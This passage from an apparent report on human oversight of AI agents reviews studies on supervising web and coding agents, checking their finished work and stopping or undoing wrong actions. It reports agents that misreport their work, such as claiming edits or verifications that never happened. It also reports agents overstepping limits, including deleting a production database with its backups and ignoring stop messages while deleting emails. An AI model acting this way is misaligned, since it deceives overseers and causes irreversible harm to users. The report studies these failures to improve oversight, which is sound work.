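| Paused to ask the user | 5 | 33% | 54% |

If the recordings resembled the earlier runs, a participant could do well on the first 11 tasks by letting the video play. The other five tasks are a better test of the participant. On four of them, people avoided the dark pattern more often when they watched Operator than when they worked alone, but they still fell for it nearly half the time. On the fifth, where a website misled users into thinking they had to create an account, 40 percent avoided the dark pattern when working alone and 25 percent did when watching Operator.

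Some of the improvement also came from participants abandoning tasks. They often ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. They avoided the dark pattern this way, sometimes without identifying it, but left the task unfinished. Someone who abandoned the card payment for a similar reason would keep the $1,200 safe but might owe a late fee.

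Watching also narrowed people's attention. Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66 percent of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59 percent of those they did alone. They tended to look only at what Operator had selected. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one participant said. Another accepted Operator's choice of trash bags, then looked at the website again and decided they might be too small.

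The screen layout made this worse. One panel showed the agent's plan in words and the other showed its actions, and eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions as a result. Thirteen said they had to guess why Operator had made a choice, such as whether it had picked a product because it was the cheapest. By contrast, participants almost always examined an action when Operator asked them to confirm it. Many wanted to make important decisions themselves, especially financial ones. One suggested that the agent present its top three choices and let the user pick.

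An explanation can help if the user has time to read it. The reasoning of Claude 3.7, another model in the study, included a note that the cart contained a duplicate item, but the model went to the checkout anyway. That note would have been useful in a trace, the record of steps, reasons and screenshots that an agent shows its user. Without it, a user would have had to spot the duplicate on the cart page before the agent moved on.

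These results apply only partly to ordinary errors, because the researchers planted the problems and designed them to mislead. When an agent picks the wrong account on a bank page that isn't designed to mislead, the mistake may be easier to catch because no confusing wording hides it. Participants working alone were fairly good at noticing a plain mismatch with what they wanted, and 70 percent corrected the extra item in the cart. But on an ordinary page, the user also sees nothing suspicious that would prompt them to check. If the user never specified which of two cards to pay, the agent's choice may not look like a mistake.

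### Preventing errors and correcting them

While an agent is running, the user has to recognise a problem and act on it before the agent moves on. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four oversight strategies with 48 people in a live web environment. The strategies differed in how the user and the agent divided the work and how closely the user took part. The researchers looked separately at how often the agent took a problematic action and how often the user corrected one after it became visible.

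The strategy more reliably affected how often people faced problematic actions than whether they could correct them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies that involved a plan, but people's success at stepping in did not improve to the same degree. Having the controls was not enough, because whether people intervened also depended on whether they recognised that a risky moment called for their judgment.

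This result is more encouraging about user involvement in planning than the experiment by He and colleagues, where editing made all three correct plans worse on average. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they used different agents and tasks, and the earlier one relied on GPT-3.5.

Preventing errors is valuable even if people get no better at correcting them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent selects the wrong account in 20 of 100 payments without a plan and in 10 of 100 with one, and that users correct half of these mistakes either way. The plan then reduces uncorrected mistakes from ten to five. Users also correct only five mistakes instead of ten, so counting successful interventions would make the better system look worse.

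No strategy was best on all of the participants' ratings. The strategies differed most clearly in how much participants trusted the agent, and these differences depended on the context.

### When people step in

Guo and colleagues' 400 sessions form a dataset called CowCorpus, which contains more than 4,200 actions. Twenty people each did ten set tasks and ten of their own choosing on real websites, using an open-source agent that let them pause it, do some steps themselves and hand control back. On average, users performed 1.6 of the 8.7 actions in a set task and 0.9 of the 7.0 actions in a task of their own. These averages imply about 500 user actions in total, but the paper also reports 1,476, so the exact share of actions performed by users is uncertain.

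People stepped in for several reasons:

- The agent made a mistake or got stuck. In one product search, it selected a location filter too early.
- The agent went against a preference. Some users had stated theirs, such as shoes under $100. Others had left out a detail, such as the brand of toothpaste, and specified it only after they saw the agent choose.
- The website was too difficult for the agent. Dropdown menus and tests that screen out bots were common obstacles.
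- The user expected trouble. Some people took control before anything had gone wrong, especially to avoid a mistake they could not undo or on tasks they had already had to repeat.

The toothpaste example shows an advantage of watching the agent rather than approving a plan. Users can't check a plan against a preference they haven't thought of yet. Someone who asks an agent to pay a card from savings might see the remaining balance on the screen and only then decide to keep that money.

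Guo and colleagues then grouped the participants by how often they stepped in, how many actions they took, when they took them, and whether they gave control back.

| Pattern | How often the user steps in | When | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Almost never | Not applicable | The agent finishes alone |
| Takeover | Seldom | Usually late | The user tends to finish the task |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | Control goes back and forth |
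| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | The agent resumes work |

The researchers set the grouping method to produce four groups, so the data don't prove that exactly four kinds of user exist. With only 20 people, some of the groups must be small. The differences still matter for payments, because a hands-off user depends almost entirely on the agent's confirmation prompts, while a takeover user may step in only after the agent has clicked "Pay".

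Late intervention was probably harmless in most of these sessions, because few of the tasks committed the user to anything. About 58 percent of the tasks that people chose themselves involved looking up information, and less than 5 percent involved products or services, such as buying a sweater. People might watch more closely when the agent is making a payment. CowCorpus records when people acted but not how many errors they overlooked, so the hands-off users may have missed mistakes, or the agent may have made fewer.

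### Predicting when the user will step in

If an agent could predict when the user would step in, it could pause there, and the user wouldn't have to watch every step. Guo and colleagues trained models to make this prediction. At each step, the model receives the current page, the actions so far and the agent's proposed next action, and chooses whether the agent should ask the user or continue.

The best model correctly predicted whether users would step in at 85.3 percent of the test steps. A model that never predicted an intervention would score the same, because users stepped in at only about 15 percent of those steps. The F1 score is more informative, as it combines the share of interventions that the model predicts with the share of its predicted interventions that actually occur. It runs from 0 to 1, and the best model scored 0.302.

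The published scores make it possible to work out what happened on the 251 test steps:

| | The model asks | The model continues |
|---|---|---|
| The user stepped in | 8 | 29 |
| The user did not step in | 8 | 206 |

The model predicted 8 of the 37 interventions and raised 8 false alarms. If a payment agent paused only when such a model predicted an intervention, it would go ahead in more than three-quarters of the cases where the user would have stepped in. Such models could help a payment agent ask useful extra questions, but they miss far too many interventions to replace a fixed prompt before the payment.

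Users still liked an agent with predictions. When Guo and colleagues built such models into a web agent, 16 people rated it on measures such as effort, sense of control and speed. Their ratings were on average 36.8 percent higher than those for the earlier version. Twelve of the 16 were new recruits who hadn't rated the earlier version, so some of the difference may come from who took part. The ratings also don't show whether the agent prevented any errors.

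Learning from interventions has another weakness. If users tend to overlook a certain kind of mistake, such as a payee whose name resembles the right one, the training data will label those steps as ones where the agent was right to continue. The model would then learn not to alert users to the mistakes they tend to miss.

### How readiness fades

Researchers studied the difficulty of supervising machines long before web agents existed. In the 1983 paper "Ironies of automation", Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and deprives them of the practice they need when the automation fails. Later studies found that people tend to monitor a reliable system less closely. They fall "out of the loop", understanding less of what the system is doing and finding it harder to step in.

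Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, looked for similar lapses with a coding agent. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed an automatic check, and in two it passed the check but contained a silent defect. The researchers told participants beforehand that the check covered only basic functions.

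A silent defect is like a payment that the bank accepts but that goes to the wrong company. In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose the problem, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants reviewed the code after the agent had finished writing it, so they did not have to stop it in time. Even so, they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. The table shows how far they got.

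| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all of these stages. Most failures came from checks that could not have exposed the defect. Someone supervising a payment could make the same mistake by confirming that the bank's page shows "Payment sent" without checking the payee's name.

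People who missed a defect seldom knew it. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix one, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent about six minutes on the tasks they failed and 11 minutes on those where they succeeded. Beginner programmers fixed about 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that, for payments, knowing how one's own accounts work may help more than experience with agents.

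A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people did the tasks in the order with a correct task in between, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the drop as suggestive. It fits Anthropic's experiment, where testers became less likely to reject a dangerous command as a session went on.

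Detailed feedback may have a more lasting effect. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had worked. They then fixed 51 percent of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28 percent in the first. They made extra checks about as often as before but recognised more of the defects. Practice may explain part of this increase in fixes.

### Older and blind users

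People who find websites hard to use may gain the most from an agent but may also find it harder to supervise. There is very little evidence about older people. Only one of the 31 first-time users in Shome and colleagues' study was 65 or over. That participant was reluctant to ask the agent a question because it took so long, and complained that the agent had not asked about hotel preferences, such as one bed or two. Participants in Tang and colleagues' experiment were 31 on average, and nobody in the programming study was over 35.

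Blind people face a more basic obstacle, because many agents show their work through screenshots and changes on the page. For *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) therefore built an interface that works with screen readers, which read the screen aloud or send it to a braille display. Users could give an agent commands, follow its progress and review its actions. Eight blind people used it for three weeks in desktop programs such as Word and Excel.

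The agent, which ran on GPT-5, fully completed 52.5 percent of their 1,258 commands. It partly completed another 34 percent, finishing about two-thirds of the necessary steps on average before it failed. A half-finished task can be worse than one that never started, because the user has to find out what the agent has already changed. On a payment form, that could mean checking every field with a screen reader to find the error.

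A false report is also harder to check without sight. In one case, the agent wrongly reported that Word had no option for the custom margins a user wanted. To check this, a blind user would have to go through the menus one item at a time, rather than glance through them as a sighted user could.

Some participants avoided using the agent for banking, passwords or personal documents. The success rates therefore apply only to tasks that participants were willing to give it, and Kodandaram and colleagues provide little evidence about how blind users would supervise a payment.

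*Morae* describes an agent that pauses for users to make choices, which could reduce their need to watch it. Before designing it, the researchers had two totally blind and two legally blind people use a web agent for a week. The researchers collected 638 commands and marked the steps where the agent should have asked for more information. An agent that stops at such a step and asks, "Savings or checking?" gives blind and sighted users the same chance to correct it. But it has to recognise that there is a choice to make, and if it selects checking by mistake and treats the selection as savings, nothing will prompt it to ask.

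## Checking the result after the agent has finished

Users who didn't watch the agent, or who missed something while watching, can still find errors by checking the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people do this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first study, eight of the 12 said they wanted to do something else while the agent ran and come back later.

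Someone who checks afterwards doesn't have to keep up with the agent, but by then the agent has usually taken the committing action. The main risk is over-reliance, or accepting an agent's work when it is wrong.

### The aquarium tickets

All three studies used Magentic-UI, an experimental web agent that lets users edit its plan, take over its browser and approve irreversible actions. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They had used agents before, but not this one.

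| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website | 10 | 5 |
| Work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

These results measure the combined performance of the user and the agent, because participants could change the plan or try again. The researchers also graded leniently. Only one of the ten recipe lists was fully correct, but they accepted four others as good enough.

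In the ticket task, a family of two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old planned to visit the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year. The calculation is simple once the prices are known:

Saving = 4 × the family's tickets for one day − the family's annual passes

In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. If its estimate for one child's ticket was $5 too high, the saving would be $20 too high, because that ticket counts four times. The answer would still be a plausible dollar amount. Three of the six participants noticed the estimate, but none of those three then found the correct answer.

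The task also left other choices open. Of the three participants who noticed that ticket prices varied by day, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. The aquarium also charged residents of Washington State different prices. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed they lived elsewhere, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

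The website's layout seems to have determined whether the agent assumed the family were residents. It consistently treated them as non-residents at the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box, and as residents at a children's museum that lists all its prices on one page. A user who sees only the final saving cannot spot this unstated assumption.

A more basic problem is that the agent's log can be wrong, as it was for the one wrong pizza order. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order, and the log listed three items as added. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two items.

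Many participants looked only at the final result, or looked further only if it seemed unlikely. Three had doubts about how the agent was working but decided not to check. One of them saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Nine participants complained that the trace was too long, repetitive or hard to follow.

### Three ways to summarise a finished run

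In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether shorter summaries would help. Participants saw a question, the agent's answer and one of three displays, and then judged whether the answer was correct. They could also open the full trace.

| Display | What the user sees | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in boxes, with arrows for their order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
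| Citation | A short written justification, with links to highlighted screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | A checklist of what the answer must satisfy, and a list of choices the agent made | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

A flowchart of the ticket task might have boxes for opening the aquarium's website, finding the prices and calculating the saving. A person would follow the same steps, so the flowchart would look correct even though the agent guessed one of the prices. The third display could list "price for a five-year-old" as an unmet requirement and "not a Washington resident" as an assumption, so that the user could disagree with a specific item.

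Six participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Judging the process this way can show whether the agent's method would work if every step succeeded, but not whether every step did succeed. The plausible plans in He and colleagues' experiment misled people in much the same way.

Four participants trusted a wrong answer because the display contained supporting evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes other research in which people took similar shortcuts, treating fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. A language model can easily produce both, even when the answer is wrong.

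The ranking of the three displays is tentative because the numbers are small. Judging from the percentages, participants recognised 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 wrong answers with the respective displays. Each display also had its own questions, so the errors shown with the flowchart may have been harder to recognise.

The scoring also complicates the comparison between displays. The researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response to both wrong answers in the citation display, but to only one of the two in each of the other displays. Participants took the longest with the requirements display and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and two for the citations. This extra checking may partly explain the requirements display's better result.

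### Faster checks, but more false confidence

For the third study, the researchers combined the most useful features in a new interface. Each requirement had a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red X, with links to the relevant text and screenshots in the trace. Twelve new participants judged eight finished runs each, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. In one run, the agent calculated that a group would save $195 with annual passes to the Philadelphia Museum of Art, when the correct figure was $265.

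The study reports its results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For the time people took to recognise a wrong answer, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The average fell from 270.8 seconds with the ordinary trace to 229.6 with the new interface, a difference of −41.2 seconds.
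2. The standard deviation of the two groups combined was about 61.7 seconds, and −41.2 ÷ 61.7 is −0.67.
3. Small samples tend to exaggerate this ratio, so a correction reduces it by about 3 percent, to −0.65.

The table adds a 95 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effects that fit the data.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
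| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence after missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer right answers. The published averages imply that participants rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface, but recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface. When participants missed an error, they felt surer of their judgment with the new interface.

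The check marks may be part of the reason. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green check mark. Users may have treated it as independent confirmation. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to confirm, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. In the ticket task, for example, the agent could multiply correctly but use a price it had guessed.

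With samples this small, the size of each effect is very uncertain. The interface could save a lot of time or slightly slow people down. It could also improve accuracy considerably or reduce it, so the study does not show that accuracy stays the same. Of the three effects, only the rise in confidence has an interval that excludes zero, and it barely does. The intervals for time and confidence are probably too narrow, because they treat several judgments by the same person as independent.

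The three studies are better evidence of how people miss errors than of how often they do. The participants knew their job was to judge the answer and could search the web while doing so. Several said they would not make that much effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

### What a trace contains

Most steps in a web agent's trace are of no use for checking the result. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 recorded runs by web agents, which averaged 12.3 steps. On average, only 3.1 of those steps contained evidence for or against the final answer. The rest were mostly scrolling, loading pages and failed attempts.

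The usual alternatives to a full trace leave out important details. A written summary may not match what the agent did. A link may open the right page without the filters the agent used, so the user sees different results. HANSEL, a research system, picks out the relevant pages and reopens them with the agent's filters and search terms. If the agent searched for apartments in the wrong city, the user can see this and correct the search on the same page.

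In an experiment with 14 people, HANSEL reduced the time and effort participants spent on tasks they completed correctly. It found 86 percent of the relevant pages in the recorded runs, so a user who relied on it alone would miss about one in seven. It is better suited to searches than to payments, because once an agent has submitted a payment form, the user usually can't reopen the form as it was and has to rely on a screenshot or the bank's record.

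In *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 regular users of agents reviewed finished runs that contained errors. They found more errors when they could see a diagram of the agent's steps. They succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence, so the diagram may have helped by showing them where to look. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared their flowchart with other summaries, not with having no summary, so its poor result doesn't necessarily conflict with this finding.

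Agents themselves make poor use of the evidence in their traces. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyses runs that failed. In 68 of them, or 72 percent, the trace contained information that contradicted the mistake before the failure became visible. Agents acted on this information in only seven runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on unchanged. In one case, an agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

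Asking an agent whether it is sure is therefore a weak check, as agents' false claims of completion in *CURA* also suggest. Users may do better to check the trace for contradictions, since most of these failed runs contained at least one.

### Failures that users report

The studies so far gave people finished runs and told them to look for errors. Ordinary users aren't told to look, but their own accounts show some of the failures they find. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities. A language model identified 4,367 posts in which an agent had handled a task in a way the user did not expect. These posts contained 6,623 failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 types. The table lists six of these types, each with an equivalent for the $1,200 card payment.

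| Type of failure | Share of reported failures | Equivalent in the card payment |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps running without making progress | 15.4% | Reloads the payment page until the deadline has passed |
| Ignores an explicit instruction | 13.0% | Pays from checking after the user said savings |
| Departs from the expected procedure | 11.5% | Pays today when the agreed plan was Thursday |
| Reports actions it never took | 10.3% | Reports a payment that the bank never received |
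| Does work outside the task | 7.5% | Changes the automatic payment settings too |
| Takes a serious step without asking | 4.2% | Submits the payment without a confirmation prompt |

These figures are shares of complaints, not failure rates. The model also missed about a third of the failures in a hand-labelled sample, and the complaints leave out errors that users never noticed.

Agents can report actions they never took, which misleads anyone who relies on their summaries. In an example the researchers based on real posts, a user asked a coding agent to create one file and replace a paragraph in three others. The agent reported that it had done everything, but the new file was empty and the other three were unchanged. When the user objected, the agent insisted that the edits had gone through. The user discovered the problem only by opening the files, and the equivalent for a payment would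 be checking the account.

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read short scenarios for five of the 23 failure types and rated how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the types, users generally expected the more severe failures to be harder to notice (rank correlation ρ = −0.61, where −1 means one ranking is the exact reverse of the other and 1 means they are the same). Actions that the agent reported but never took were among the types that ranked as both severe and hard to notice.

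If this also holds for real transactions, simple averages would understate the expected loss, as in the earlier example of glaring and subtle errors. But the survey participants gave opinions about written scenarios and didn't have to detect real failures. Some may have rated a failure as severe because it seemed hard to notice.

People who had experienced a type of failure rated it less severe and easier to notice than did people who only considered it plausible. They may have learned from experience how to spot it. But people know they have experienced a failure only if they noticed it, so their ratings would make such failures seem easier to notice than they are.

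Users also forget failures. At the start of the survey, only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure, and together they recalled 14 of the 23 types. After reading the scenarios, participants together recognised all 23 types from experience. A company that simply asks customers whether its agent has made mistakes would therefore miss some, including some that customers noticed at the time.

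Participants also described what they had changed, or would change, after a failure. Among those who had experienced the failure, the most common long-term change was giving the agent clearer instructions, at 36 percent of the changes they described. People tended to check more by hand after an agent had misreported its work, and to restrict its permissions after it had exceeded its authority. One participant no longer trusts the agent's summary and now always looks at the agent's changes before accepting them. The survey did not test whether any of these measures worked.

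The findings come largely from people who write software. The largest Reddit communities were about programming or running language models, and 45 percent of the survey participants worked in software engineering. Programmers can often compare the old and new versions of a file and discard the changes. Two participants who had thrown away an agent's work rated the failure as slightly serious or not serious at all, but someone whose $1,200 went to the wrong company would probably rate that failure as more serious.

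### Working out what went wrong

Clearer instructions help only if the user knows what the agent got wrong. Liu, Sra and colleagues (2026) began their work on *ReUseIt*, a system that helps agents repeat web tasks reliably, by studying how people diagnose failures. Six people each examined three failed tasks, such as a flight search, using a screen recording and a list of the agent's steps. The participants knew that the agent had failed, so the study tested whether they could find the cause, not whether they would have noticed the failure.

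Participants each spent about 15 minutes looking for the causes of the agent's mistakes, or roughly five minutes per task, while a typical run took the agent only about a minute and a half. Many of the mistakes were small, such as clicking the "+" next to "children" to add an adult, or choosing a round trip when the user had asked for a one-way flight. Missing filters were fairly easy to see. Other causes remained uncertain even after several viewings, and one participant couldn't tell whether a click had failed because of the agent or a glitch on the website.

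The participants then each spent about another 15 minutes rewriting the agent's instructions. With these changes, the agent's success rate rose by only about 5.4 percentage points. One participant said that doing the task by hand would have been quicker.

A user reviewing a payment often doesn't need to work out why the agent made a mistake. They can tell the payment went wrong by seeing that the money came from their checking account instead of savings. The cause matters mainly if the user wants the agent to make next month's payment too.

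*ReUseIt* has the agent do some of the checking itself. It learns from failed runs which conditions to test before and after a step, such as whether a field shows exactly the value the user specified. With these checks and a list of ways to recover, the agent's success rate rose from 24.2 to 70.1 percent of runs across 15 sets of tasks. In a payment, such a check could catch a wrong amount, such as 351200, before the agent submits it, but not the wrong card if the instruction never named one.

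### Checks that would pass anyway

People can also check a result carefully and still learn nothing about the error. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants nearly always made extra checks on the programs with silent defects, but in 23 of the 71 cases these were generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In another five, participants tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect.

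In the task where the program ignored refunds, a participant might test it with a $50 charge and a cancelled charge, and get the correct total of $50. The test is sensible, because the program also had to handle cancelled charges, but it passes whether or not the program handles refunds.

Likewise, a check on a payment is informative only if its result would probably be different when something is wrong. The table uses invented figures to compare two checks for a hypothetical agent that sends 2 percent of its payments to the wrong company.

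| Check | Passes if the payee is right | Passes if the payee is wrong | Chance of a wrong payee after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page reads "Payment sent" | 100% | 95% | 1.9% |
| The payee matches the user's card statement | 99% | 1% | 0.02% |

For the first check, the calculation is:

(0.02 × 0.95) ÷ (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 1.00) = 0.019, or 1.9 percent

The first check reduces the risk only from 2 to 1.9 percent, because the bank shows the same message whichever company gets the money. The second reduces it to about 0.02 percent. Reading the message, looking at the receipt number and saving a copy of the page would all fail to reveal a wrong payee.

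Dissanayake and colleagues also found that people's sense of how carefully they had checked was a better sign of whether they had caught a defect than their confidence was. Sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed another rated their checking, on average, almost a point higher on a five-point scale for the defect they caught. Confidence was about equally high whether or not people had fixed the defect. Users deciding whether to look again should perhaps consider what they have compared rather than how sure they feel.

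The study's success rates do not apply to payments. Participants worked on short programs with defects planted by the researchers, and the share who fixed a defect ranged from 8 to 75 percent depending on the task. A card payment is easier to check in one respect, because it has only a few important details and the user usually knows what they should be. But a programmer can rerun a program with different inputs as often as necessary, while a user cannot safely repeat a $1,200 payment to test it. Users checking payments probably share the participants' tendency to take a passed check as proof that everything is right.

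### Records the agent did not write

The most useful checks compare the original request with a record that the agent did not write, such as the cart in the failed pizza order or the card company's alert in the egg purchase. No studies seem to have measured how well people catch a web agent's mistakes by reading receipts or account records, so the case for doing so rests on reasoning and on examples like these.

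| Transaction | Record to open | What to compare | What the record may not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online order | The merchant's receipt or order page | Items, quantities, delivery address and full total | A second order from another shop |
| Card payment | The bank's transaction list | Payee, amount, source account and number of payments | Whether the right card received the money |
| The same payment, once it has arrived | The card company's account page | Card, amount and date received | Which of the user's accounts the money came from |
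| Medical appointment | The provider's portal | Patient, date, location and type of visit | Whether the insurer will pay |

Users should open the bank's app or website themselves, because an agent asked to read the transaction list may repeat its original mistake, such as misreading a minus sign or confusing a checking account with a savings account. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents show screenshots or short video replays after a task. A screenshot of the merchant's confirmation page is better evidence than the agent's own summary, but it shows only one page at one moment.

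Records such as a merchant's receipt are independent of the agent's own report, but they repeat any wrong details the agent entered, like an old delivery address. The receipt proves that the merchant accepted the order, but only the user can tell that the address is wrong. The error is easier to spot with the original request at hand, because the details may seem plausible to someone who reads the receipt first.

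When an agent makes an assumption without telling the user, the user may need to check a second record to notice the resulting error. Suppose the user has two credit cards and asks the agent to pay the $1,200 balance on one, but the agent pays the other. The bank's transaction list shows $1,200 going from savings to a card company, as expected. If the same company issued both cards, even the payee's name looks right. The user could find the error on the intended card's account page, which would still show a $1,200 balance.

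A user who checks immediately after the agent finishes has the best chance of stopping a wrong payment, but the record may still be incomplete. After a timeout, for example, the bank's list may show one payment at first and a duplicate a little later. For an important payment, it makes sense to check immediately and again when the payment should have arrived, while there is still time to pay by hand before the deadline if it hasn't.

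How much checking is worthwhile depends on the amount at stake:

Value of a check = chance of error × chance the check reveals it × chance of then reversing it × size of loss

Suppose 2 percent of payments are wrong, users find 90 percent of the errors when they check, and they can reverse half of those. Checking a $1,200 payment then saves $10.80 on average, while checking a $12 order saves about 11 cents. Few people would spend two minutes checking the $12 order, but many would check the $1,200 payment, especially if losing the money would leave them unable to pay the rent.

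## Stopping and undoing a wrong action

A user's options after an error depend on how far the action has gone. While the agent is still working, the user can stop it. If it has finished, the user may still be able to undo the result without help, for example by removing an item from a cart. But if the effect has already reached another person or company, such as a shop that has shipped the goods, the user needs their help.

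| | Still running | Done but reversible | Passed to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart item | The agent is choosing a size | The item is in the cart | Seldom happens, unless the cart holds the last ticket |
| Order | The agent is filling in the checkout page | The shop has accepted the order but not packed it | The parcel is on its way |
| Transfer | The agent is filling in the payment form | The bank has scheduled the payment for a later date | The recipient has the money |
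| Submitted form | The agent is filling in the form | The office has the form, but nobody has acted on it | The office has acted on it, for example by giving away an appointment |

How long an action can be reversed usually depends on the recipient's rules. One shop may allow cancellation for an hour and another for a day, while an instant transfer can't be reversed once it is sent.

Stopping the agent may not stop the transaction. If the user presses stop just after the agent clicks "Pay", the bank still has the instruction. Pressing stop is useful even then, because it keeps the agent from clicking "Pay" again.

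### Four ways that repair fails

Wang and colleagues sorted 695 documented incidents, including the egg purchase, into 12 types of failure, four of which concern what happens after an error. They also recorded how independently the agent was working. At low autonomy, the user takes part at every step, as in a conversation with a chatbot. At high autonomy, the agent leads, and the user only delegates the task, approves proposals or observes.

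| Type of failure | What it means | Low autonomy | High autonomy | A high-autonomy case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected failure | Nobody notices the error before it affects later actions or other people | 114 | 38 | A coding agent wrote a login check that blocked the wrong people, and over 170 apps shipped with the flaw |
| No time to intervene | Someone can see the problem but has no real chance to stop it | 6 | 54 | A coding agent deleted a company's database and backups in about nine seconds |
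| Failed stop | An attempt to stop the agent, or to hand over to a person, doesn't work | 25 | 17 | A telecom company's bot kept sending out technicians while staff tried to stop it |
| No effective repair | The people affected can't undo the action, correct the result or get a remedy | 22 | 20 | An agent told to clear one project's temporary files deleted a whole drive |

The deleted database belonged to PocketOS, a rental management platform. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the deletion caused a 30-hour outage. The deletion took nine seconds, less than the average time for a single action in Guo and colleagues' sessions, so even someone watching closely would probably have been too late to stop it.

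Lack of time to intervene differs most between the two levels of autonomy. It appears in 22 percent of the 242 high-autonomy incidents but only 1 percent of the 453 low-autonomy ones. This may be because a chatbot's wrong answer often has no effect until a person acts on it, whereas an agent can act on its own mistake immediately.

As with boundary violations, these counts don't measure how common the failures are. The two databases that Wang and colleagues used rely on media reports and over-represent severe or newsworthy cases, so a duplicate payment that a card company quietly refunds would seldom appear in either. They also omit failures that nobody ever detects.

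The comparison between levels of autonomy also mixes older and newer systems. The incidents span a decade, and most of the high-autonomy ones come from its later years. Some of the difference may therefore come from changes in the products over time or from what journalists chose to cover.

The figure of 695 is too low even as a count of the incidents in the databases. The researchers checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over, and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 228 incidents, or roughly a quarter of the relevant ones. Each of the 23 fitted one of the 12 existing types, so the list of types seems more complete than the counts.

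### The inbox that kept emptying

In one case, the user noticed the problem in time but could not stop the agent from a phone. Summer Yue, who directs AI safety research at Meta, was using OpenClaw to manage email. Yue had first tried the agent on a small practice inbox, with an instruction to check before acting (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). The real inbox was much larger. A language model can take in only so much text at once, so the software summarised the earlier conversation to make room. The summary left out the instruction to check first, according to TechBriefly (2026), and the agent began deleting emails in bulk.

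Yue typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent continued. Yue then ran to the computer the agent was on and stopped it there. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails.

The wording of the messages may have been part of the problem. OpenClaw's manual now lists all three among the phrases that abort a task when sent as a separate message. The code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that an earlier list had only six single words, including "stop" and "abort". If Yue's version used that list, it would have treated the longer messages as ordinary conversation. A plain "stop" might then have worked, but a user in a hurry can't be expected to know that.

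Wang and colleagues describe the emails as irreversibly deleted, which may be too strong. Willison (2026) describes screenshots in which the agent issued a command to "trash" old messages. Email services usually keep messages in the trash for some time, so Yue may have been able to recover at least some of them.

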